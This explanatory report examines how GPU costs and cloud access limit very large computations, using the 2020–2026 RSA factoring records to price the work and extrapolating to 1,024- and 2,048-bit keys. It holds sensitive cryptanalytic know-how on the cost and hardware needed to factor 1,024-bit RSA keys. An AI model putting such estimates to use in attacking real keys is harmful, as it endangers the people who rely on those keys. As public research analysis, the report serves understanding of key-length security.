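# Does the cost of GPU compute limit who can run very large computations, and what does cloud access change?

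## What makes a computation large, and how is its cost counted?

A very large computation is one that would take a single processor years, so getting the answer within weeks or months requires many processors working at once. Breaking a cryptographic key, simulating a physical system, and searching an enormous number of candidate solutions can all be this large. Much of this work now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw images and now also used to train and run artificial intelligence. GPUs are expensive. AI companies have a great many of them, universities and agencies own some, and almost everyone else rents. Scientists, codebreakers, and lately governments have a practical interest in how far the price and scarcity of GPUs determine who can run very large computations.

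Compute governance means using control or knowledge of computing hardware ("compute") to steer what people do with it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is a good place to intervene in AI because officials can detect chips, count them and restrict access to them. It therefore matters whether cost already prevents most people from running very large computations or a modest budget is enough.

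### RSA as a yardstick

Some of the best-documented large computations are attempts to break RSA, an encryption scheme that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977. An RSA user publishes a large number, N, and keeps secret the two prime numbers whose product is N. In a toy example, N is 3,233 and the primes are 53 and 61. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message to the user or to check the user's signature. Decrypting and signing require a private key, which is easy to calculate from the two primes but, if the key is well made and large enough, infeasible to calculate without them. Anyone who finds the primes can therefore read the user's messages and forge the user's signature. *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey from late 2019 in which 90% of the certificates that secure internet connections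 used RSA signatures.

In 1991 the inventors' company published a list of such numbers as a public challenge, with cash prizes, as Scientific American recounts in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* The prizes ended long ago, but people still work through the list, and they factored two more of its numbers in September 2026. Some of the numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, so RSA-260, which has 260 digits (862 bits), is larger than RSA-768, which has 768 bits, as Cook (2026) points out in *New RSA number factored*. Keys in use today should have at least 2,048 bits, far more than any number on the list that has been publicly factored. Factoring is a good way to measure the cost of computing because anyone can check the answer with a single multiplication and the teams usually publish how much machine time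 they used.

### What a GPU does that an ordinary processor does not

An ordinary processor (CPU) is designed to run a sequence of instructions, called a thread, as fast as possible, and it can run a few tens of threads at a time. A GPU runs thousands. Each thread runs more slowly than it would on a CPU, but the GPU does far more work overall, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to programming its GPUs. This is because a GPU devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic, while a CPU devotes more to storing data close at hand and managing the order of instructions.

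How much a GPU's thousands of slow threads help depends on the job. If a program has to check a billion numbers for divisibility by 7,919, a GPU can do thousands of checks at once because none depends on the result of another. But if a program has to calculate the billionth term of a sequence in which every term depends on the one before it, it has to work through the terms in order, so a single fast thread finishes sooner.

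The GPU also depends on a CPU to direct it. The two usually sit on separate circuit boards, each with its own memory. *GPU Hardware and Software Ecosystem* describes an arrangement in which the CPU copies data into the GPU's memory, starts the computation and copies the results back. A program that copies data between the two memories too often leaves an expensive GPU idle.

Factoring suits GPUs well, though adapting it to them took work. *cuda-mpqs* (Heinrichs and Januszewski, 2026) describes a program that runs every stage of a factorisation on the GPU. On the larger chips tested, the time to factor a 100-digit number fell in proportion to the number of arithmetic cores.

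### GPU-hours, core-years and FLOP

A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. A job of 1,000 GPU-hours might take one GPU six weeks or 1,000 GPUs one hour, if the work can be split among that many. A GPU-year is 8,760 GPU-hours.

The core-year, an older unit used for CPUs, is the work one core does in one year. A modern CPU contains several cores, each of which is a processor. Cores differ in speed, so careful authors specify which one they mean. Boudot and colleagues use a core of the Intel Xeon Gold 6130, a 16-core server chip running at 2.1 GHz. By that measure, factoring the 240-digit number RSA-240 took them about 1,000 core-years. The next record, RSA-250, took roughly 2,700 core-years, according to Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

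A total in core-years doesn't determine how long a computation takes, because that also depends on how many cores run at once. One preparatory step for RSA-240 took about 76 core-years of computation, which the team finished in 12 days by using many clusters, the equivalent of about 2,300 cores in constant use. Schneier (2026) reports that a recent attack on 1,024-bit RSA, which lets the attacker forge certain unformatted signatures without finding the primes, took 1,380 core-years over five months. That is equivalent to about 3,300 cores in constant use. With a tenth as many cores, the same work would take about four years.

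A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Counting FLOP measures the work done regardless of which chip did it, so lawmakers who set thresholds for AI training use this unit. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. FLOP is a poor measure of some work. Sastry and colleagues rate chips in operations of any kind per second, because AI developers increasingly train with low-precision numbers. Factoring uses whole numbers, and Heinrichs and Januszewski had to write their own arithmetic for integers of up to 512 bits. A factoring job could occupy thousands of GPUs and add very little to a strict count of FLOP.

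Core-years cannot be converted to GPU-years at a fixed rate, partly because devices that each count as one GPU vary widely in speed. The program cuda-mpqs factors the 100-digit number RSA-100 in 51 seconds on an H100, a data-centre chip. It takes 2 minutes 20 seconds on an A100, the data-centre chip of the previous generation, and almost 40 minutes on a small 25-watt board, 47 times as long as on the H100.

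The number of CPUs that one GPU can match also depends on the task and how it is programmed. In *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, an older study of one step in factoring, a single GPU could match 3 to 10 four-core CPUs. These ratios are a poor guide to the GPU time needed for RSA-250, because the chips in the study are long out of date and the other steps of the job behave differently. Applied to RSA-250's 2,700 core-years, they would give a range of about 68 to 225 GPU-years.

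The number of GPU-hours also depends on the method. Heinrichs and Januszewski factored the 155-digit RSA-155 in about 700 GPU-hours on H100s, and they estimate that factoring the same number on the same chips would have taken about 1,200 without one refinement of their algorithm. A figure in GPU-hours therefore describes a particular program on a particular chip, and it can go out of date when someone improves either.

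### Three ways to pay for the same job

Someone who rents pays a simple product:

*cost of renting = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour*

The market cost of a computation is the GPU time it uses, priced at the going rental rate. People usually quote this figure, even for jobs run on GPUs that nobody rented.

An owner has already bought the machine and has to spread its price over the hours in which it does something useful. Staff and the building cost much the same whether the machine is busy or not, so they belong in the same sum:

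*cost of owning = GPU-hours × [(purchase price + lifetime cost of staff and building) ÷ useful hours + power and cooling per hour]*

The third case is a machine that somebody has already paid for and that would otherwise stand idle. The purchase price drops out, since the owner has spent that money whatever happens next:

*cost of using idle machines = GPU-hours × (extra electricity per hour + value per hour of the best other use)*

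A hypothetical job of 100,000 GPU-hours, or a little over 11 GPU-years, would cost $300,000 to rent at $3 per GPU-hour. This price and those that follow are illustrative.

Suppose an owner pays $40,000 for each GPU, including its share of the server and network, and it lasts four years. Staff and building cost $2,800 per GPU per year, and power and cooling cost 13 cents per hour of use. If the GPU is busy 80% of the time, it delivers about 7,000 useful hours a year at $1.96 each, and the job costs $196,000. At 20%, each useful hour costs $7.44 and the same job costs $744,000. At these prices, owning becomes cheaper than renting once the machines are busy for slightly more than half the year.

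The owner also has to spend far more than $196,000 up front, because finishing in about three months takes 48 GPUs, which cost $1.92 million. A university that runs its cluster day and night for hundreds of users can fairly charge a tenth of that to the job, but a newcomer with only one computation to run can't do the same unless someone else will take over the machines afterwards.

The job costs much less for someone whose GPUs would otherwise sit idle. An idle server still draws some power, so the job adds only the difference between idle and full-load power use. If that difference costs 9 cents an hour, including cooling, the job adds about $9,000 to the electricity bill. This marginal cost, the amount the computation adds to the bills of someone who already has the machines, is about 3% of the market cost.

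Whether $9,000 is the true cost depends on what else the GPUs could have done. If they were free only in scattered gaps between other jobs, too short or awkward to sell, they may have had no other use, in which case $9,000 is the full cost. If the owner could have rented them out for a net $1.50 an hour, the job also costs $150,000 in lost income, which doesn't appear on any bill. The Information reports, in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that AI companies have been renting out spare machines. The same computation can therefore correctly be said to cost $300,000, $196,000, $159,000 or $9,000, so a reader needs to know how a given figure was calculated.

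None of the formulas includes the time of the people who write the software, or the runs that fail.

### Private, cloud and internal lab capacity

Anyone running a computation on a GPU must either possess the chip or rent it from someone who does, as Sastry and colleagues put it. Separating AI developers from others who possess chips helps show who can run which computations, because AI developers now work on a different scale from everyone else.

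Private capacity means machines that a university, agency or company other than an AI developer owns and runs for its own work. Heinrichs and Januszewski factored RSA-155 on private capacity, using 64 GPUs at PC2, a computing centre at Paderborn University. Cloud capacity is what a provider rents out, by the hour or under a longer contract. Internal lab capacity means GPUs that AI developers own or lease long term and use for their own models and staff. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with the company's model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). He ran the job on idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

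These kinds of capacity overlap slightly. An AI developer that rents out its spare servers turns internal lab capacity into cloud capacity for as long as the contract lasts. The different kinds also don't have separate cost formulas, since a university's cluster and an AI company's can both stand idle over the holidays.

### Money, availability, skill and permission

Four barriers can keep someone from running a very large computation, and they have different remedies. People often say that somebody "can't afford the compute" when the obstacle isn't money.

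Money is the plainest, and the formulas above measure it. A grant or a fall in prices removes it.

Availability is whether a buyer can get the chips at all. Someone with $300,000 still needs a provider with 48 suitable GPUs free for the next three months. Manufacturers cannot quickly make more when demand jumps. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a supply chain in which one company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on machines from a single supplier, ASML. A buyer who is willing to pay may therefore have to wait, though scarcity also raises prices, which can make this barrier look like a lack of money.

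Skill is knowing how to use many GPUs to solve a problem. The program cuda-mpqs runs to about 63,000 lines of code, and because it has been published, the next person to factor a number of that size can skip most of the work of writing it. Skill can also reduce the money needed, because a better method uses fewer GPU-hours. In November 2026 Kovacs reported, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, that AI agents working with cryptographers had found two ways to cut the cost of attacking 1024-bit RSA keys. Money can also make up for missing skill. When Anthropic used its models to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, the person running the experiment had no particularly relevant expertise in cryptography and only managed the project, according to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*. The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000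 in model usage fees.

Permission is the consent of whoever controls the machines, or of the state. The holder of a chip can shut a user out by cutting the chip's network connection or power, and governments restrict the sale of advanced chips to some countries. Such restrictions are much harder to enforce on ideas than on hardware. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA algorithm, and failed. An employee may need very little money to run a computation on an AI company's idle GPUs, but does need the employer's consent, and an outsider with $300,000 has no obvious way to buy that consent.

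## What did the record factorisations of 2026 cost?

The four largest RSA numbers publicly factored are RSA-250, RSA-260, RSA-270 and RSA-896. All four factorisations used the number field sieve, the fastest known practical method for factoring large numbers on non-quantum computers. A team of researchers factored RSA-250 in 2020 using tens of thousands of machines. A single engineer at an AI company factored each of the other three between September and November 2026. The method has five steps that place very different demands on hardware, which helps explain the cost.

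### From one large number to two primes

A number N that is the product of two primes can be factored using two squares, x² and y², whose difference is divisible by N. That difference equals (x − y)(x + y), so unless N divides one of the brackets outright, each bracket is divisible by one of the two primes. The greatest common divisor of N and x − y is then a prime factor of N. A computer can calculate this divisor almost instantly, but finding x and y is hard.

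In the earlier toy example, dividing 59² by 3,233 leaves a remainder of 248, and dividing 65² by 3,233 leaves 992. Neither remainder is a square, but 248 is 2³ × 31 and 992 is 2⁵ × 31, so their product is 2⁸ × 31², which is 496². Multiplying 59 by 65 gives 3,835, which leaves a remainder of 602 when divided by 3,233. So 3,233 divides 602² − 496². The difference 602 − 496 is 106, and the greatest common divisor of 106 and 3,233 is 53, one of the two prime factors of 3,233.

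The method is to collect numbers that factor entirely into small primes, then multiply some of them together so that every prime appears an even number of times. The quadratic sieve, the older method that Heinrichs and Januszewski used for RSA-155, works much like the toy example. The number field sieve becomes faster somewhere above 100 digits, because the numbers that must factor into small primes are much smaller.

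The first step, polynomial selection, takes N and produces two polynomials with a common root modulo N, meaning a whole number at which N divides the values of both. For 3,233, one such pair is x³ + 2x² + 6x + 13 and x − 14. At x = 14, the first equals 3,233 and the second equals zero. Finding some pair is trivial (this one comes from writing 3,233 in base 14), but a good pair gives smaller values, which split into small primes more often. The pair chosen for RSA-155 in 1999 was about 13.5 times as productive as a random one. The search for a good pair is a long series of independent trials, so each machine needs little memory and doesn't have to exchange data with the others. Computer scientists call such work loosely coupled.

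Sieving uses the two polynomials to produce relations. The program runs through pairs of whole numbers (a, b) and calculates one value from each polynomial, which in the toy example are a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 13b³ and a − 14b. If the program accepts only primes below 20, the pair (−1, 1) counts as a relation because its values, 8 and −15, have no prime factors except 2, 3 and 5. The pair (2, 1) gives 41 and −12, and the program rejects it because 41 is a prime above the limit.

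Multiples of a prime come at regular intervals, so the program can find which values the small primes divide without testing every value against every prime, which would take far too long. For a fixed b, if 31 divides the value for some a, it also divides the values for a + 31, a + 62 and so on. The program keeps a large table in memory with an entry for each candidate, marks every 31st entry from that a, and does the same for the other primes. Candidates with enough marks go on to cofactorisation, which examines what remains of the value after the program has divided out the small primes. Marking needs quick access to a lot of memory inside each machine, but no links between machines, because each can take its own batch of candidates.

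Filtering turns the relations into a matrix. The program discards duplicates and any relation containing a prime found in no other relation, since that prime could never appear an even number of times. It then merges some of the remaining relations to make the matrix smaller. This step involves little arithmetic, but the relations have to be gathered in one place with plenty of memory and disk space.

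Each row of the matrix stands for a relation or a merged group of relations, and each column for a prime. An entry is 1 if the prime appears an odd number of times and 0 otherwise. The linear algebra step finds sets of rows whose sum is even in every column. Almost all the entries are 0, so programs store only the positions of the 1s. Textbook elimination would fill the matrix with new 1s until it no longer fitted in memory, so programs multiply the matrix by a vector, multiply the matrix by the result, and repeat this millions of times.

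Each multiplication needs the result of the one before. If the matrix is too large for one machine, several machines must share it and swap pieces of the vector at every round, so a slow network delays them all. Such work is called tightly coupled. In 1999 nearly 300 workstations and PCs did the sieving for RSA-155, but a Cray supercomputer in Amsterdam handled the matrix. Block Wiedemann, an algorithm now common for this step, eases the problem by dividing the job into a few sequences of multiplications that can run separately, but each sequence still needs machines with fast links.

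The square root step calculates x and y from one of the sets of rows. One of the two squares belongs to a number field, the enlarged number system that gives the method its name. The field is built from the first polynomial, and extracting a square root in it is awkward, but the step still takes only hours. Each set has about a 50% chance of failing, so teams try several. For RSA-140, also factored in 1999, three of the four sets the team tried produced the factors, each after 14 to 19 hours of processor time.

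### RSA-250, the last record on ordinary processors

The RSA-250 team used CADO-NFS, an open-source program for the number field sieve. The computation took roughly 2,700 core-years, with 2,450 for sieving and 250 for the matrix, according to the announcement that Schneier reproduces. The work took a few months. If it took three, about 11,000 cores ran continuously.

Sieving therefore took about nine-tenths of the time, which made it the obvious place to cut the cost of the next record. It was also the part that the team could spread over machines around the world.

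Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team and a researcher at the French institute INRIA, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. That would be about 8,100 core-years. Nobody publicly factored RSA-260 for another six years.

### RSA-260

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 and published a technical account on Cognition's website six days later. The fullest summary of its figures is kjfriedo's article *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz. It gives the GPU time for each step and Lu's estimate of the market cost, about $414,000.

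The GPU time adds up to 4,923 GPU-days, or 118,152 GPU-hours. Dividing $414,000 by that number gives $3.50 per GPU-hour, or $84 per GPU-day. The last column of the table below applies this price to each step.

| Step | GPU-days | Share of GPU time | Cost at $3.50 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | 643 | 13% | $54,000 |
| Sieving | 3,813 | 77.5% | $320,000 |
| Linear algebra | 467 | 9.5% | $39,000 |
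| Total | 4,923 | 100% | $414,000 |

The breakdown doesn't include filtering or the square root. Neither involves enough arithmetic to add much to a GPU bill, though both need computers with a lot of memory. If Lu's $414,000 includes any of the cost of these computers, it implies a price slightly below $3.50 per GPU-hour.

Sieving produced about 13.85 billion relations, or 42 per second for each GPU. Only 8.3 billion were unique. Duplicates on this scale are normal because of how the search is divided. Each batch covers pairs for which a particular large prime divides one of the values, and the same pair can qualify for several batches. At 150 bytes per relation, an assumed but reasonable size, the full collection would occupy about two terabytes.

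Filtering produced a matrix with about 656 million rows, nearly a hundred times as many as the one for RSA-155. It had 98.4 billion non-zero entries, or 150 per row. Storing the position of each entry in four bytes takes 394 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a matrix like this needs at least five of them, not counting space for the vectors. Solving the matrix accounts for less than a tenth of the cost, but it's the step that needs GPUs that are close together and well connected. Someone with hundreds of GPUs scattered around the world could have done the sieving for RSA-260 but not solved the matrix.

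The factors came about two weeks after the main computation started, which implies that roughly 350 GPUs were running on average, or about 300 if polynomial selection was done beforehand. Lu ran the job on spare and fragmented capacity in Cognition's own clusters, not on GPUs rented for the purpose, and put the marginal cost at zero. Whether that is right depends on what else those GPUs could have been doing.

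### What early reports got wrong

Lu posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260", which was enough for anyone to check the result, and Cook wrote about it the same day. The public had little other information for the first few days. Lu also attributed his success to paper and pencil, perhaps as a joke.

Scientific American presumed that he had picked primes at random and divided RSA-260 by each until one worked. This can't be right. More than 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits are small enough to be the smaller factor. A billion computers, each trying a billion primes per second, would need more than 10¹⁰¹ years to try them all. A lucky guess is possible, but far too unlikely to plan a computation around.

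The article also wrongly described the sieving behind RSA-250 as removing non-primes so that only primes remain to be tested. That describes the sieve of Eratosthenes, an ancient method for listing primes. The number field sieve, which was used for RSA-250, looks for non-primes that break up completely into small factors, and it never tries out candidates for the answer.

The article reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but kjfriedo reports that Cognition's programming agent, Devin, helped to write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. The article also included another Cognition engineer's suggestion that the work may have taken at least seven months. The main computation took two weeks, so if that suggestion is accurate, most of the time must have gone on preparation.

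### RSA-896 and RSA-270

Sixteen days after Lu's announcement, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896. His announcement page contains little besides the number and its two factors. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the factorisation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, reports that he used up to 2,048 GPUs.

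These figures are consistent. Thirty GPU-years in ten days is an average of about 1,100 GPUs, a little over half the maximum. The job ran on idle machines, and the number of those changes all the time, so one would expect a large gap between the average and the maximum.

Thirty GPU-years is 262,800 GPU-hours. At Lu's price of $3.50 an hour, the market cost of factoring RSA-896 is about $920,000. This figure is derived from the GPU time for one company's computation and the price that an engineer at another company used. A 50-cent change in the hourly price changes it by about $131,000, and the 30 GPU-years is itself a round number, so the cost is best given as a little under $1 million. The RSA inventors' company once offered a $75,000 prize for factoring this number, about a twelfth of the market cost.

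Weis had skipped RSA-270, the next number on the list after RSA-260. Lu announced its factors on 12 November, and *Is RSA broken?* lists them as verified. RSA-270 and RSA-896 both have 270 digits, but RSA-270 is smaller, at 895 bits, so factoring it didn't set a record. The website lists the method as the number field sieve on GPUs but gives no machine time.

The cost can still be estimated roughly. By the standard formula for the running time of the number field sieve, a typical 895-bit number is about 3% easier to factor than an 896-bit one and about 2.5 times as hard as RSA-260. Scaling down from Weis's run gives 29 GPU-years, and scaling up from Lu's earlier run gives 34. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, that is between $0.9 million and a little over $1 million. Lu may have paid less if he had improved his program since September.

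The factors of a much longer number, the 385-digit 2¹²⁷⁷ − 1, also appeared in September. The number's simple form allows a faster variant of the method, the special number field sieve. RSA numbers have no such form, so the result doesn't show that anyone could factor a 385-digit RSA number.

### How much came from software and how much from more GPUs

None of the September results involved a new factoring algorithm. According to kjfriedo, RSA-260 was factored with a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS running a well-known method. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes September's 270-digit factorisation to the coordination of computing capacity. Two months later, Kovacs reports, Google DeepMind's agents used new mathematics to find a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys.

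Before Lu's work, *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* had already used GPUs for the arithmetic-heavy check at the end of the sieving step, which left the CPUs free for the sieving itself. This split made sense at the time because sieving makes small changes at scattered places in a large table in memory, which suits a CPU's design better. Lu moved the sieving onto the GPUs as well, along with the linear algebra.

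Lu estimates that this made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known approach. This can be roughly checked against Thomé's forecast that RSA-260 would need three times the sieving of RSA-250, which implies about 7,350 core-years on the RSA-250 team's reference processors. Lu's GPUs did it in 10.4 GPU-years, so each one replaced about 700 cores. At 5 cents per core-hour, roughly what large cloud providers charge, 700 cores cost $35 an hour, ten times as much as a GPU at $3.50. The tenfold saving is therefore believable, though the check depends on the assumed price of a core and on a forecast that Thomé gave only as a rough figure.

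Not all of the saving comes from programming, because the port also let the sieve run on chips that have improved a great deal, as the gap between an A100 and an H100 in the tests of cuda-mpqs illustrates. The effects of the better program and the better chips are hard to separate, since the old program couldn't run on the new chips at all. They were easier to separate for earlier records. The team that factored RSA-240 in 2019 estimated that, compared with the factoring of RSA-768 ten years before, better algorithms had made the work three to four times faster and better computers only 1.25 to 1.67 times faster.

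The step from RSA-260 to RSA-896 looks quite different. The relative work figures in the table come from applying the standard formula to the length of each number.

| Number | Bits | Work relative to RSA-250 | Machine time | Elapsed time | Market cost at $3.50 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 1 | 2,700 core-years | a few months | not applicable |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 2.6 | 13.5 GPU-years | about two weeks | $414,000 |
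| RSA-270 | 895 | 6.5 | 29–34 GPU-years (derived) | not given | $0.9–1.0 million (derived) |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 6.7 | about 30 GPU-years | ten days | about $920,000 (derived) |

RSA-896 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260 by the formula, and Weis used about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as Lu. The gap between the two ratios is small, and may be because Weis's program was somewhat more efficient or his GPUs somewhat faster. He handled most of the extra work by running about three times as many GPUs on average, and he finished in ten days instead of Lu's fourteen.

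Weis probably didn't get his program from Lu, either. Cognition's public copy of its code is dated 25 September, six days after Weis finished. His run took ten days, so it must have started at about the time Lu published his technical account, and Weis would have needed working software of his own by then. Two engineers at two companies therefore seem to have independently moved the same open-source program to GPUs within weeks of each other, although nobody had publicly done so at this scale in the previous six years.

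Using more GPUs finishes the job sooner but doesn't make it cheaper. Sieving time falls almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. Linear algebra speeds up less, because adding GPUs also adds communication, and past a certain point they spend more time exchanging data than multiplying.

The software, by contrast, makes every job of this kind cheaper. Scaling down Lu's GPU time for RSA-260 by the difference in difficulty suggests that RSA-250 would now take about 5 GPU-years, or roughly $150,000 at his price. That is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate based on the older ratios between GPUs and CPUs.

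## How much further does a larger budget reach?

Factoring RSA-896 would have cost a little under $1 million at market rates, and RSA keys in use today are more than twice as long. The cost of factoring one of them depends on how quickly the work grows with the length of the number. The standard formula for the number field sieve, which gave the relative work figures for the records, describes this growth well enough for rough prices.

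### The running time of the number field sieve

The number of operations needed to factor a number N is roughly

*work = exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))*

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp. Each bit of N adds about 0.693 to ln N, so ln N is about 621 for an 896-bit number and 710 for a 1,024-bit one. Between those two sizes, ln ln N rises only from 6.43 to 6.57. The constant 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9, and it applies to the best choice of polynomials and of the limit on small primes.

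The sieve is fast because its exponent grows roughly with the cube root of the number's length. With trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to the square root of N, the exponent grows in direct proportion to the length. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) gives a figure of up to 2^(n/2) divisions for an n-bit number, so every two extra bits double the work. Trial division therefore takes exponential time. A polynomial-time method would have an exponent that grows only with the logarithm of the length, and no practical key length would then be comfortably safe. The sieve falls between the two, and mathematicians call it subexponential.

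Until recently the formula rested on unproven assumptions about how often the sieve's values split into small primes. On 25 November 2026 Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic that factoring is possible in time of this type with an exponent of 1/3. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best previous proven result, from 1992, had an exponent of 1/2. Rumours that AI had broken RSA were already spreading, but the advice on key lengths stayed the same. *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, pointed out that the proof concerns the existing sieve and makes it no faster.

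### From 896 bits to 1,024 and 2,048

The formula counts abstract operations and leaves out how many of them a GPU completes in an hour, so it can't give a price on its own. Dividing the result for one length by the result for another gives their relative work without needing that rate. For 896 bits the exponent is 1.923 × 8.532 × 3.458, or 56.74. For 1,024 bits it is 1.923 × 8.920 × 3.506, or 60.14. The difference is 3.40, and exp(3.40) is 30, so a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one.

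A computation 30 times as large as Weis's 30 GPU-years would take 900 GPU-years and cost about $28 million at $3.50 per GPU-hour. Ten thousand GPUs could finish it in 33 days if the work divided perfectly among them.

At 2,048 bits the exponent is 81.02, which is 24.28 higher than at 896 bits. The work is therefore e^24.28, or 3.5 × 10¹⁰, times as large. That is about a trillion GPU-years, which would take a hundred million GPUs about ten thousand years.

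The table extends the calculation to other lengths. *Is RSA broken?* gives the same ratios for 928 bits and above. RSA-280, the smallest number on the RSA list that nobody has publicly factored, has 928 bits.

| Length in bits | Work relative to RSA-896 | GPU-years | Market cost at $3.50 per GPU-hour | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.025 | 0.7 | $23,000 | a small company, some individuals |
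| 896 | 1 | 30 | $920,000 | a mid-sized company, a large research grant |
| 928 | 2.4 | 72 | $2.2 million | the same, with more difficulty |
| 1,024 | 30 | 900 | $28 million | a government agency, a large company |
| 1,536 | 3 million | 90 million | $2.8 trillion | nobody |
| 2,048 | 35 billion | 1 trillion | $32 quadrillion | nobody |

Only the 1,024-bit row is open to much debate. An intelligence agency or any large technology company could easily afford $28 million. A company with 10,000 idle GPUs would pay far less. At the illustrative 9 cents per GPU-hour for extra electricity, 900 GPU-years would add about $700,000, plus whatever the machines could have earned elsewhere. Nobody has publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA key, but relying on the price as protection against a state would be unwise.

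The prices apply to well-made keys, since a careless choice of primes can make a long key cheap to break. *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026) describes a faster way to factor N when its two primes are close together, and also says that the known sieves are too slow for 2,048-bit keys.

### How reliable is the estimate for 1,024 bits?

The full formula has an extra term in the constant, which Thomé's lecture slides on the sieve, *CSE291-14* (2022), give as (64/9)^(1/3) + o(1). Here o(1) is an amount that shrinks towards zero as N grows. At 1,024 bits this term isn't zero, and nobody knows its exact value. It cancels out of the ratios above only if it is about the same at both lengths. If the true constant were 0.02 higher at 1,024 bits than at 896, the $28 million estimate would almost double.

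The formula works well for small increases in key size. It predicts that RSA-250 takes 2.7 times the work of RSA-240, and the actual machine time rose from about 1,000 to 2,700 core-years. But those two numbers are only 34 bits apart, and the step from 896 to 1,024 bits is nearly four times as large. The estimates for 2,048 bits are even less precise. Cook calculates that a 2,048-bit key would take about 2³⁴ (17 billion) times as much effort as RSA-260, while the formula used here gives about 90 billion. Either figure puts a 2,048-bit key out of reach, but a fivefold difference would matter a great deal to someone budgeting for a 1,024-bit key.

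A larger key also requires more memory. In theory the number of matrix rows grows with the square root of the total work, so the matrix for a 1,024-bit key would have some 5.8 billion rows, about nine times as many as the one for RSA-260. Numbering that many positions takes five bytes per entry instead of four, so the entries would fill over four terabytes, or the memory of at least 55 H100s. A cluster of that size is easy to find, but the computing time is harder to supply. It should grow about 78-fold, from Lu's 467 GPU-days to roughly 100 GPU-years, on GPUs that must keep exchanging data. Finishing the matrix step in three months would take about 400 closely linked GPUs, even if communication didn't slow them down. The sieving could also run less efficiently, because larger tables may no longer fit comfortably in each GPU's memory.

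Cryptographers at Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and Inria recently estimated that directly factoring RSA-1024, a 1,024-bit key, would take 500,000 to a million core-years, according to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. Scaling up RSA-250 with the formula gives 540,000 core-years, at the low end of their range. If one GPU replaces about 700 cores, as in the rough comparison for RSA-260, their range is 710 to 1,430 GPU-years, or $22 million to $44 million. The $28 million figure is therefore plausible, though the check isn't fully independent, since both estimates extrapolate from records set with the same method.

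On ordinary processors at 5 cents per core-hour, the same job would cost between $220 million and $440 million. In 2026 the saving comes from chips that companies buy in bulk for AI, whereas earlier researchers looked to purpose-built machines. Tromer, Shamir and Kortsmit (2003), in *Factoring estimates for a 1024-bit RSA modulus*, estimated how productive the sieve would be on this number with the settings proposed for TWIRL, a design for a factoring machine.

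### What ten times the money buys

At 896 bits, each extra bit adds about 2.8% to the work, so doubling the budget makes it possible to factor numbers 25 bits longer. Ten times the budget adds about 86 bits, for a total of 982, and a hundred times is enough for about 1,070 bits. A thousand times the cost of factoring RSA-896, or $920 million, would be enough for numbers of up to about 1,170 bits.

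These gains are small compared with the differences in difficulty between common key lengths. Moving from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about 1.2 billion, while the key's owner needs at most about eight times as long to sign a message. The owner can offset any realistic increase in an attacker's budget by changing one setting, if all the old devices and software accept longer keys.

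A larger budget helps even less with brute-force search, which means trying every key. For a good symmetric cipher, where sender and receiver share one secret key, nobody knows a much better attack. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so ten times the budget extends the search by only 3.3 bits. Cook finds that factoring RSA-260 takes about as much effort as searching for a 74-bit symmetric key, while a 2,048-bit RSA key corresponds to 107 bits. The 2,048-bit key is 1,186 bits longer than RSA-260 but adds only 33 bits of brute-force security, or one bit for every 36. This is why RSA keys have to be much longer than symmetric ones.

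The method also affects how many more digits a larger budget buys. Heinrichs and Januszewski list timings for another program running the older quadratic sieve on ordinary processors. The work rose from just under one core-hour for 100 digits to 11,664 for 150, or between six and seven times for every ten digits. At that rate, a tenfold budget buys about 12 more digits. With the number field sieve, the same increase buys 26 more digits near the size of RSA-896. Part of the difference is due to the size of the numbers, since the quadratic sieve timings are for shorter ones, and with both methods each extra digit multiplies the work by less as numbers get longer.

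### Sharing the cost between targets

The costs given so far are for attacking a single key. An attacker with many targets can sometimes do most of the work once and reuse it, spreading the cost across several keys.

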